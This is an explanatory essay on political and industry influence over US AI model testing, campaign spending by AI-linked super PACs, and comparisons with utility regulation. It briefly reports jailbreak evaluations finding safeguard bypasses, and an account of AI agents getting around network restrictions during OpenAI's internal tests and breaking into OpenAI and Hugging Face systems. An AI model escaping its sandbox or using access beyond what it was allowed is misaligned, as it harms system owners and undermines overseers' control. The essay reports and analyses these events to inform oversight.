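NIST had trouble publishing bad news about AI models even before Trump returned to office. In October 2024 about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems, including Meta's Llama model, in an exercise run by NIST staff outside the centre. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, but NIST never released the report. People familiar with the matter told Wired magazine that officials held it back to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. A former NIST employee said releasing such studies had been "very difficult" under Biden too.

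If Wired's sources are right, officials gave way to a president-elect who had ordered nothing. A researcher who looked for political control only in written orders would miss such a case. The silence also spared the companies some embarrassment, but their representatives had attended the exercise, and Wired's sources blamed politics.

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, removed "safety" from the institute's name and said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The original institute had assessed AI risks and published safety benchmarks. The renamed centre was to help companies develop voluntary standards, test models for national security risks, and look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

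The centre's mission changed within five months of Trump's return to office, as the theory of political control predicts. Public choice theory can also explain the change, since AI companies would presumably like a government laboratory that helps them and promises not to limit them. The staff's values can't explain the new mission, but they may be why so much of the earlier work continued. Transformer's sources say the centre still tests frontier models as it did under Biden.

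Later in 2025 the centre published an unflattering evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, comparing three of its models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. When staff used a common form of jailbreaking, phrasing requests to get past a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates".

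All three accounts can explain this report. Trump's AI Action Plan had required the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese models. American developers gained from a rival's bad publicity, and Stigler listed the suppression of rival products among the favours industries seek. The staff may also have simply reported what they measured, and the 94 per cent figure may be accurate. An equally harsh public report on an American model would be better evidence of the centre's independence.

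### Four days in April

In February 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Two months later Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of the centre. Four days after that, the White House asked him to resign. Some officials attributed the request to the feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times.

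Political control explains Burns's dismissal much better than pressure from the AI industry in general, because the White House removed a man who came from one of the industry's leading companies. A rival of Anthropic could have wanted him gone, but there is no public evidence that one asked for his removal. The dismissal also somewhat indirectly supports the public spirit account. If officials feared that Burns would run the centre according to beliefs he had brought from Anthropic, they too thought that a director's values affect an agency's decisions.

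His successor, Chris Fall, had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). He was the third testing chief the administration had lost in about a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. The Commerce Department gave no reason, so his departure does not help in choosing between the accounts. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director, and the centre still had no permanent director in early November.

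Other staff have left, although the Associated Press does not say how many. People with a sense of mission might leave once an agency no longer lets them publish, while people who want more money might leave at any time. One would need to know when they resigned and where they went to distinguish between these motives.

### Who wanted the reports to stop?

In May 2026 the centre announced that it would work with Google, Microsoft and xAI. White House officials told it to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order on AI. Trump signed the order on 2 June. The order directed federal agencies to ask leading developers to voluntarily submit their most capable models for cybersecurity tests before release, according to Reuters' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026).

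Administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, then told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order, according to unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. The Associated Press confirmed in November that the centre had stopped publishing them.

Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted security officials to have more say over model testing. Companies including OpenAI had been arguing that the centre should keep its power. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, warned that overzealous testing by anyone could slow the release of new models. Analysts told the Journal that companies might have to rethink their release plans if security officials could judge a model too risky.

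The officials who ordered the halt were, if anything, less convenient for the companies than the centre was. This is evidence against the simplest form of regulatory capture, in which the industry silences a tester that causes it trouble. Companies may still benefit when nobody publishes their failures, but neither the Journal nor the Associated Press reports that a company asked for this. Political control is the better explanation, along with rivalry inside the administration over who exercises it.

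The Pentagon did something similar that year when its weapons-testing office took its annual reports off the public internet, although the law requires it to publish them. An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to piece together the military's weaknesses, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Critics suspected that the Pentagon was trying to avoid scrutiny, since the defence secretary had already cut the office's staff by about 74 per cent. The parallel suggests that the administration may restrict test results for reasons unrelated to AI companies. It doesn't rule out industry pressure in general, because arms makers also prefer to keep their failures out of public view.

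In August members of Congress asked why the AI centre's reports had stopped. They may have had little hope of an answer. In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained in *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2026) that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. Her complaint concerned the whole department. Congress funds the centre, but the White House has prevailed on whether its reports are published.

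The halt does not cover everything the centre writes. On 24 November it asked for public comments on a draft guide, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, and "uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using a model, for instance to build a weapon. A guide to methods need not embarrass a company or reveal a weakness in a particular model, so neither the developers nor the security officials had much reason to stop it.

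"SI" is in the guide's title because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". On 29 September he ordered agencies to replace it with "super intelligence" in official correspondence and other public documents (National Law Review, *FDA Publishes Update on Use of “Super Intelligence” in Human Foods Program*, 2026). The order presumably led to the centre's latest renaming, which is the clearest but least important example of political control in its history.

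### Why would OpenAI want a stronger tester?

In the week Trump signed the June order, OpenAI published a policy blueprint that called for giving the centre more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told reporters that the centre could carry out sophisticated tests and had relationships with the leading companies.

On the public choice account, OpenAI would gain a tester it already knows, which is probably easier to deal with than security officials who might hold up a release. In 2026 the administration did delay OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. A government test could also reassure customers, and large developers can more easily afford the staff to handle it than small ones can. The centre also describes itself as "industry's primary point of contact" in the US government. If the centre owed its budget to OpenAI's lobbying, its managers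 would have a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

On the public spirit account, Lehane and his colleagues at OpenAI may sincerely want someone outside the company to check its models, but the beliefs of the centre's staff matter more. The staff should test OpenAI's models just as strictly whether or not the company supports their budget. Outsiders can't check whether they do, because the assessments are unpublished.

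If political control is the main force, OpenAI's request will succeed only where it suits the president or Congress. So far it has achieved little. The centre stopped publishing, and its $10 million allocation has not grown. Congress has shown more interest than the White House. In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would write the centre into law and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs about $100 million but withdrew an amendment for that amount. According to FedScoop, he said nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Transformer's sources blame a House rule that capped the sum at $20 million.

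OpenAI did not get what it asked for. This is weak evidence against the idea that the largest developers control federal AI policy, because a company can ask for something in public without working hard to get it.

### Closer to the White House

On 12 October the news site The Information reported that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Lutnick had apparently invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier, so the department had been willing to share at least some control.

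The Associated Press report of 8 November describes a looser arrangement. Two former government officials said that people at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously because they feared repercussions for current staff. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. An informal arrangement is harder for Congress to examine than a written order.

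There is a good argument that closeness to the president could make the centre stronger. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its two most advanced models. The centre seems to have tested the technology only days before, yet Transformer found that its evaluations had little influence on the outcome. The people who mattered were Sacks, Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. A testing body that cannot give orders needs someone powerful to read its results, and Kratsios and Cairncross are much closer to the president than a unit inside NIST is. Kratsios has also said publicly that the centre could use more resources.

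Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. The Anthropic episode gives this concern some support, because business leaders were among the people the president listened to. If politicians are mainly go-betweens, as Stigler thought, a company would need to influence only the people the centre's scientists report to, not the scientists themselves.

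Whether it helps for the scientists to work close to officials depends mostly on what the White House wants from the tests. Officials who want to know which models are dangerous will make better decisions with the scientists nearby. If officials prefer convenient answers, the scientists can no longer bypass them by publishing. The halt in publication makes it hard to know which is happening, since the evidence would be in the unpublished assessments.

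The centre may also have less to do. In September leading developers signed a voluntary accord with Trump that relies on internal controls and outside auditors. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* says that in October he created the force to coordinate federal policy, and that it reports directly to him and Wiles. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech report from December, says that the companies promised to hire their auditors by the end of 2026. They also want an independent committee that will assess compliance with the accord to meet by 31 January 2027. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked the Associated Press what role this left for government testing. Companies can restrict what outside evaluators and the centre see, or stop working with them, but they don't pay the centre's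 staff.

### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute has no direct regulatory powers either, but it publishes critical findings about leading models. Transformer compared the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic released with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. The documents listed multiple vulnerabilities that the British institute had found and none from the American centre, although the developers are American. The British institute has more than three times as many staff as the American centre, which may explain much of the difference. The American centre could also have found faults that the companies did not credit to it.

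The British institute is close to political leaders and the security services. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. The institute still publishes, so such ties evidently need not stop a testing body from doing so. The decision to withhold the American centre's assessments therefore matters more than whom the centre reports to.

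British ministers may find it easier to allow criticism of OpenAI and Anthropic because neither is a British company. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the institute's treatment of its models would be a harder test of independence.

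## AI companies' money, hiring and evidence in US policymaking

The federal testing centre can't order a company to do anything, so legislators make the decisions that matter most to AI developers. Congress could pass binding rules or stop the states from enforcing theirs. Before the 2026 midterm elections, AI companies, their executives and their investors gave more than $180 million to political groups linked to the industry, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Campaign Legal Center advocates tighter limits on such spending.

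### Two groups with opposite aims

Much of the money went to two networks of super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. One, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave it $25 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm, which has invested in OpenAI, gave $50 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025) reports that two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded the rival network, Public First. Its affiliate Public First Action has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

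*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not allow the network's non-profit arm to spend the company's gift on elections. Anthropic's donations are therefore a poor measure of its campaign spending. But a gift that pays for a group's other work can free other donors' money for elections.

The main dispute between the networks is over pre-emption, a federal law that would block states from passing or enforcing their own AI rules. Leading the Future (2025) called for a "smart, clear, and consistent national regulatory framework" when it announced its first advertisements. It opposes rules that would "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Public First wants stricter rules, and Public First Action opposes pre-emption. Both sides say they favour regulation, so a candidate's promise to regulate AI is weak evidence of which side she agrees with.

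Voters could not always tell from the advertisements that there was a connection to AI. Leading the Future's first advertisement in Texas praised Chris Gober, a Republican lawyer, as a "Trump conservative" and mentioned "promoting American technology investment", but Gold notes that it did not mention AI directly.

### What the money won

The most expensive contest was a June 2026 Democratic primary for Congress in New York. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written New York's AI safety law, ran and lost. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, more than two-fifths of what the two networks spent on primaries.

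The side that spent nearly twice as much lost, so money alone did not decide the race. It is harder to say whether the $8 million made a difference. The attacks seemed to help Bores when they began in 2025, as he was far from the front of a crowded field until the industry singled him out, according to Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*.

NDTV Profit gives these totals for the whole election:

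| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Notable winners | Ben McAdams (Utah) | Scott Wiener (California) and Manny Rutinel (Colorado), who wrote state AI laws |
| Notable defeats | Senator Darline Graham (South Carolina) | Alex Bores (New York) |

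Leading the Future's better election record mostly reflects its choice of candidates. It backed many politicians in safe seats, some of whom had hardly any record on AI. Supporting candidates who are sure to win doesn't change who sits in Congress, though a donor may still hope to gain access to them.

Its riskier choices did badly. Graham lost in a state that Trump carried by 18 points, although groups in or close to the network spent $4.1 million to $4.8 million on her race, by different counts. Two Republican House candidates it supported, in Montana and North Carolina, also lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

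### Did voters' distrust limit the spending?

By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to an NBC exit poll cited by NDTV Profit. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres. By then the two networks had withdrawn from most of the close races. In the last week of October, Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. A researcher at Public Citizen, a campaign finance watchdog, told him that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI.

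Leading the Future has another explanation for spending early. According to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, the group considered money more effective in primaries, where candidates are less well known and their views on AI are easier to shape. This is plausible, and a group with that belief would have spent early even if AI had been popular with voters.

But it does not explain why donors left. Brockman backed out of giving a second $25 million after the Bores race, amid strong objections from OpenAI employees. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said in October that he would not give again. The employees' objections are a reminder that a company's staff, like an agency's, have values and can sometimes restrain the people who run it.

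Some politicians have not adopted the views of the donors who helped them. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida, but he then declared support for state AI rules that its funders oppose. McAdams has called for "federal guardrails". The public choice account can explain both men's positions if voters now have more to offer politicians than donors do. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, predicts that members of Congress will fear voters on this issue more than the industry's money.

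But industry donors who want a weak law or none may need to persuade only a minority of legislators, whereas Public First has to help build a majority. A bill must pass both houses and avoid a veto, and Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

The campaign against Bores could also have affected politicians it didn't target. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, thinks the super PAC wanted to intimidate lawmakers into keeping quiet about AI safety. A state senator who saw $8 million spent against Bores might drop her own bill without telling anyone why. Researchers could look for this effect by checking whether legislators planning to run for Congress sponsored fewer AI bills after June 2026 than colleagues with no such plans.

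The effect of the donations on policy will be harder to isolate than that of utilities' donations after 2005, because the AI networks freely chose which congressional races to spend in.

### Former officials in AI companies

Super PACs have to name their donors, but a company can hire most people without telling the public, so information about people who move between government and industry comes largely from journalists and watchdog groups. One example is *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026), written for the Revolving Door Project, which monitors such moves.

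Political appointees lose their posts when the other party wins the presidency, so most of Biden's had to find new jobs. By 2026 they could no longer offer companies favorable decisions in return for one. An AI company that hires a former appointee gets someone who knows how the agencies work and has friends among Democrats, who won control of the House in November. Current officials may still notice who gets the good jobs. To test whether this affects what they do, a researcher would have to compare the decisions of officials who later joined AI companies with those of colleagues in similar posts who did not.

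Birhane, Angius and colleagues studied 100 news articles for *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) and found ten instances of the revolving door, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, an official owned part of a company while still in office. That is a more direct conflict of interest than taking a job there after leaving office, because the official gains as soon as the company does.

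People also move from AI companies into government. Christiano and Burns brought experience from OpenAI and Anthropic to the testing centre, which could hardly test advanced models without such people. A ban on hiring from the industry would protect the centre from industry influence but deprive it of much of its expertise.

### Who cites evidence to federal agencies

When a federal agency proposes a rule, it generally has to invite public comments and consider them. Comments could lead to information capture if well-funded participants submit much more technical material than others. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines comments on AI for signs of this.

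The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 dockets, the files that agencies open for proposed rules and requests for information. They dropped comments shorter than two pages, mass-mailed copies and supplementary attachments, which left 2,664. They used a language model to identify the sources each comment cited, and checked its output against comments they had labelled by hand. They then used regression to compare different kinds of commenters, controlling for comment length and for differences between dockets and between organisations.

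The first column of figures below applies their estimates to a comment of typical length.

| Commenter | Sources cited | Ratio to businesses, all sources | Ratio to businesses, research articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 9.6 | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| Civil society organisation | 9.3 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Government body | 8.6 | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 | 1.7 | No clear difference |
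| Business | 4.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Individual | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. If companies were overwhelming agencies with research, their comments would probably contain more of it.

The result is weaker evidence against information capture than it first appears, because comparing comments of equal length removes the effect of volume. By the study's estimates, a comment that is twice as long has about 2.4 times as many citations. A business comment twice as long as a university's would therefore cite about as many sources while giving the agency's staff twice as much to read. Businesses also sent 709 of the 2,664 comments, more than any other group.

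Citations are also a poor measure of what a developer knows, because a company can tell an agency how its own model behaves without citing a source. People outside the company may be unable to check the claim. The same is true of a utility's account of its costs.

Trade associations also submit some of the industry's evidence. They cited legal sources at 3.3 times the rate of businesses, and Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write informally while their associations supply the legal argument. The "business" category covers every kind of company, so its average may not describe the few that train frontier models.

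Just 38 commenters made 55 per cent of all citations to a commenter's own work. Thirteen of them were civil society groups and ten were businesses. An agency worried about one-sided evidence should look at individual organisations as well as at industry.

Nobody yet knows whether any of these citations changed an agency's decision, since many of the 40 dockets have not led to a rule. Tran and colleagues cite mixed evidence from other rules. Work by Susan Webb Yackee and others found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, while a study of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. If businesses do win more often while citing less, they must be persuading agencies by means other than citations.

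### What experts see and what newspapers report

Wei, Ezell and colleagues give an early list of those other means in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a table of possible channels and asked which mattered most at the time.

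| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems officials take up | 15 |
| Advocacy: taking part directly in policymaking | 13 |
| Academic capture: influence through researchers | 10 |
| Information management: shaping what officials get to know | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status: officials' deference to prestigious people or companies | 7 |
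| Media capture: influence through the press | 7 |

Donations and the revolving door were not among the channels the experts named most often. They answered a year and a half before Leading the Future existed, so the list may be out of date on money. The list also reflects informed opinion about what companies were trying, and the prompt may have suggested channels the experts would not have thought of themselves.

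Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think that the AI industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The study uses the strict definition of capture, which requires harm to the public interest, but that harm is hard to establish when people disagree about what the public interest is. The experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm came up in more than half of the interviews.

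Birhane and colleagues listed 27 "capture mechanisms" in five categories, including lobbying, political contributions, bribery, "hyping technologies" and "playing victim". They then read 100 news articles and recorded 249 instances of these mechanisms. Two people coded each article separately and settled their differences by discussion.

The total depends heavily on which articles they read, and a different hundred could easily have produced 150 instances or 350. Twenty-five came from a pool of stories that experts had picked because they were about capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods around international AI summits, sampled from those with headlines that looked relevant to regulation. The first set averaged 3.2 instances per article and the second 2.3. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first set but only 3 per cent of the second.

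The two coders also often disagreed at first. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, at least one in common for another 44, and none in common for 35. They resolved their differences through discussion, but another pair might have reached different answers.

An instance on Birhane and colleagues' list of 249 need not be capture in the strict sense. A company that ignores copyright law may be doing wrong, but it has not turned a regulator away from the public interest, and a lobbyist who asks for a weaker rule has only tried to. A private threat that works perfectly will not appear in a newspaper. Birhane and colleagues say they do not measure how much capture occurs or whether the mechanisms affected any rule, but they also write that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. Their list is useful for deciding what to look for, but of little use for estimating how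 much capture there is.

### Why do AI companies ask for regulation?

Leading AI companies have publicly asked for rules on their own products, which is consistent with Stigler's theory of regulation. An essay by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the economist Bruce Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI. In Yandle's example, Baptists support a ban on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers support it because it removes their legal competition. The essay compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists and established AI companies to the bootleggers.

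Fixed compliance costs give large AI companies an advantage over smaller ones. Suppose a law requires tests and paperwork that cost any developer $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on compliance, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. The R Street Institute grants that many advocates are undoubtedly sincere and that people in the industry may share their concerns, but argues that the result is the same. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, goes further and calls big business "the father of the regulations".

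Other critics suspect the companies want too little regulation. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a group formed to oppose Leading the Future, told Reuters that some leaders "pay lip service to regulation" because they know what the public thinks. OpenAI's executives were calling for federal safety rules while money from its president, Greg Brockman, supported candidates who opposed restrictions. OpenAI says the donation was personal, and Brockman has written that supporting AI "does not mean being anti-regulation". Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed also worried more about weak rules than excessive ones. The researchers add that companies sometimes accuse each other of capture when it suits their own interests.

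A company's public statements would sound much the same whether it wanted to burden rivals, reduce danger or head off stricter rules. Its choices on particular bills should differ:

| Situation | It wants to burden rivals | It is sincerely concerned | It wants to avoid strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bill exempts small developers | Opposes the exemption | Accepts it where small developers pose little danger | Tries to widen it until it covers the company |
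| A useful safety rule would cost the company more than its rivals | Opposes the rule | Supports it anyway | Opposes the rule |
| A weak federal law would replace strict state laws | Opposes it if the state laws hurt rivals more | Opposes it | Supports it |
| The company loses its lead over competitors | Loses interest in strict rules | Keeps its position | Keeps its position |

A company's requests in private meetings would be better evidence of its beliefs than its public statements, particularly if the two differ. Its conduct where no law applies would also be better evidence. A company that delays its own model for safety reasons while competitors release theirs accepts a competitive disadvantage for its beliefs, unless it expects customers to reward it for caution.

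The third situation has already arisen. Anthropic has given at least $40 million to a group that opposes pre-emption of state rules, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls pre-emption "too blunt". This is evidence against the idea that Anthropic only wants to avoid strict rules, but it does not show whether the company wants to reduce danger or to burden smaller competitors, since strict state laws could do both. Leading the Future's donors support pre-emption, which is consistent with wanting lighter rules, though a person may also sincerely believe that fifty sets of rules would slow useful technology for little gain in safety.

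The bootlegger theory doesn't easily explain the split within the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products, and Campaign Legal Center puts the value of each at close to $1 trillion. Costly rules should protect both from start-ups about equally well, so both companies' leaders should want them. Yet OpenAI's president and one of its major investors paid for the campaign against Bores, while Anthropic and its chief executive gave money to the network that supported him. Different beliefs could explain this, and so could different business plans. Anthropic may expect to win customers with a reputation for safety, and a venture capital firm has young companies to protect.

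A divided industry should find it harder to control a regulator, since each side has the money and expertise to expose the other's weak arguments. But NDTV Profit describes both networks as "unabashed promoters of AI", and most of their money comes from people in technology. Voters who want fewer data centres or slower AI development have no comparable backer in the contest between them.

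## How far AI oversight resembles utility regulation

The evidence on utility commissions is about officials who set a monopoly's prices in public proceedings. AI oversight shares some of the conditions those officials work under, such as an industry that knows more than its regulators, but not others, such as customers who get a monthly bill.

### Several rivals instead of one monopoly

A utility has no local competitor, so few people outside the company know its costs well enough to correct its figures. AI developers have rivals whose engineers have the same skills. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies met Trump in September, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). If one of these companies told an agency that a safety test was impossible to run, a rival's engineers could say whether that was true.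 Rivalry should therefore weaken information capture on any question that divides the companies.

It gives less protection where developers agree, and most would presumably like government reviews to be short. A May draft of Trump's order on AI would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer released it to selected partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. Peltzman's model predicts a compromise nearer the industry's figure than the draft's. But officials would have chosen the same number if they thought 30 days was enough for the tests.

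Competition can also make a company want a regulator. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that each developer can slow only its own work. One that pauses alone could lose years of work without making the world safer. A developer sincerely worried about the pace may therefore want the government to slow everyone down, and so may one that hopes to stay ahead of smaller rivals.

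An AI regulator's job also differs from a utility commission's. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) describes how the Federal Communications Commission went from being "a cop on the monopoly beat" to a referee between companies after Congress opened telecommunications to competition in 1996. A regulator in that role can't escape criticism by pleasing one company, because its rival will complain. But telecommunications companies later merged into a few large ones, so AI developers may not stay as divided as they are now.

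### What a developer can move

A utility can't move its pipes and wires, so an honest commissioner may be generous to reassure the utility's investors. An AI developer can threaten to leave, because it can move its staff and trained models. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a proposal to oversee AI developers somewhat as governments oversee banks, warns that uneven rules create "regulatory havens". The threat to leave is more credible against a single state than against the whole United States, because a developer that moved abroad would still want American customers.

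Data centres are harder to move. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026, with many of the commitments lasting years. State utility commissions have some control over data centres because they regulate the companies that supply the power. CSMaP's *The Hidden Regulators*, a report from New York University, lists five kinds of authority: rulemaking, rate setting, permitting, planning and advising. These powers affect where a developer can build and what it pays for electricity, but not how it tests a model.

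Large commitments also make delay expensive, because the developer must keep making payments while a finished model earns nothing. A utility mainly fears that its regulator will set prices too low, while a developer has more reason to fight a regulator that delays its products.

### Harm without a monthly bill

Georgians could tell from their power bills that rates had risen, but people have no similar measure of how much AI has raised the risk of a cyberattack. Sometimes even the developer doesn't know what its models have done.

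Between May and July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out a series of actions on their own) got around network restrictions in OpenAI's internal training and tests and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, another AI company. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Since the company's own engineers did not recognise the problem in May, voters could hardly have punished an official for failing to do so.

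Voters notice data centres and electricity prices. A politician who wants to calm them can make data centres pay more for power, which may be good policy but does not change how AI models are tested. Public anger about AI therefore does not necessarily put pressure on the officials who check whether the models are safe.

### Tests without a public record

A utility rate case produces sworn testimony, cross-examination and an order that a court can review, whereas the federal AI testing centre works by agreement with developers. CAISI, as the centre was then called, announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give the centre versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that it can look for dangers an ordinary user would not find.

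Trump's order created a second voluntary process, for models with advanced abilities in cyberattack and defence. The threshold for including a model is secret, and the director of the National Security Agency helps to set it and decides which models meet it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticises this arrangement because no outside expert can catch a mistake. In car safety, by contrast, federal researchers crash cars into walls, share the data with the public and set national standards, as the Associated Press notes.

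Utility records are not easy to use either. CSMaP interviewed commissioners and their employees in 12 states and found that hearings are often public, but outsiders have to get past clunky websites and arcane rules. A consumer advocate with a lawyer can manage this, but a lawyer can't help her comment on a secret AI test that she doesn't know has taken place.

### Skills, time and the number of agencies

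An accountant who learns a utility's books in one rate case can use that knowledge in the next, because power lines last for decades, but AI developers replace their models within months. Fremeth and Holburn found that experienced commissioners order more price cuts. This effect of experience may apply only partly to AI oversight, because an evaluator's knowledge of a company will outlast her knowledge of its latest model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, recommends that rules often focus on a developer's procedures and activities instead of each model's properties, an approach that would make evaluators' experience more useful.

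Delays also matter more when products have short lives. If a model leads its competitors for four months, a review that delays it by 30 days takes away a quarter of that time.

Utility commissions employ accountants and engineers with much the same training as the utility's own. But most people who know how to build an advanced AI model work for the developers, whose pay the testing centre can't match. An evaluator who sees a strange result may have to ask the company what it means, and even an honest company may not know.

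Utility commissioners can read what their colleagues in other states decided, and researchers can compare some fifty commissions. Only a few government bodies test advanced AI models. The White House can remove the director of the American testing centre and halt its reports, but no single politician could do that to every utility commission. Political control should therefore explain more about federal AI testing than about electricity prices.

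### Which utility findings carry over

In this table, "strong" means the cause should work in much the same way in AI oversight. Nobody has yet measured the effect there.

| Utility finding | Transfer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioners' priorities were closer to those of staff and utility executives than to those of consumer advocates | Weak | Evaluators and developers often share training and past employers, but the developers disagree with one another |
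| Commissioners with longer terms opened more rate reviews when costs fell, as fear of criticism would predict | Strong | A developer notices a delay at once, while a wrong release may stay hidden for years |
| Elected commissions allowed lower returns | None | Voters don't elect AI evaluators, and no bill shows voters how well evaluators do their job |
| Publicly funded consumer advocates reduced utilities' returns | Weak | Advocates can see the files, call witnesses and appeal; voluntary tests give outsiders none of these rights |
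| Utilities received higher returns where donation rules loosened | Weak | Donors can influence the politicians who direct AI officials, but rival developers finance opposing sides |

The weak rating for closeness of views is the most debatable. Someone who has worked at a developer may keep its outlook, and most candidates for a job at the testing centre have few other places to learn the work. But a former employee may also have learned there to worry about the models, and her views may then be closer to those of the company's safety researchers than to its chief executive's. The survey by Gormley and colleagues doesn't cover this difference because it compared commissioners only with executives.

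The rating for donations could rise if the companies settled their differences. In Van Orden's study, donations apparently influenced commissioners through politicians, and federal AI officials depend on politicians at least as much as commissioners do. However, AI oversight has no single number like the return on equity that measures what donors get for their money.

### A hypothetical decision to delay a model

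Suppose a government evaluator can delay a new model by two months for more tests, a power the American centre does not have. The model broke into a copy of a hospital's computer network in a few of many attempts. Nobody knows whether a criminal could do the same to a real hospital, and the evaluator estimates a 30 per cent chance that the model is dangerous.

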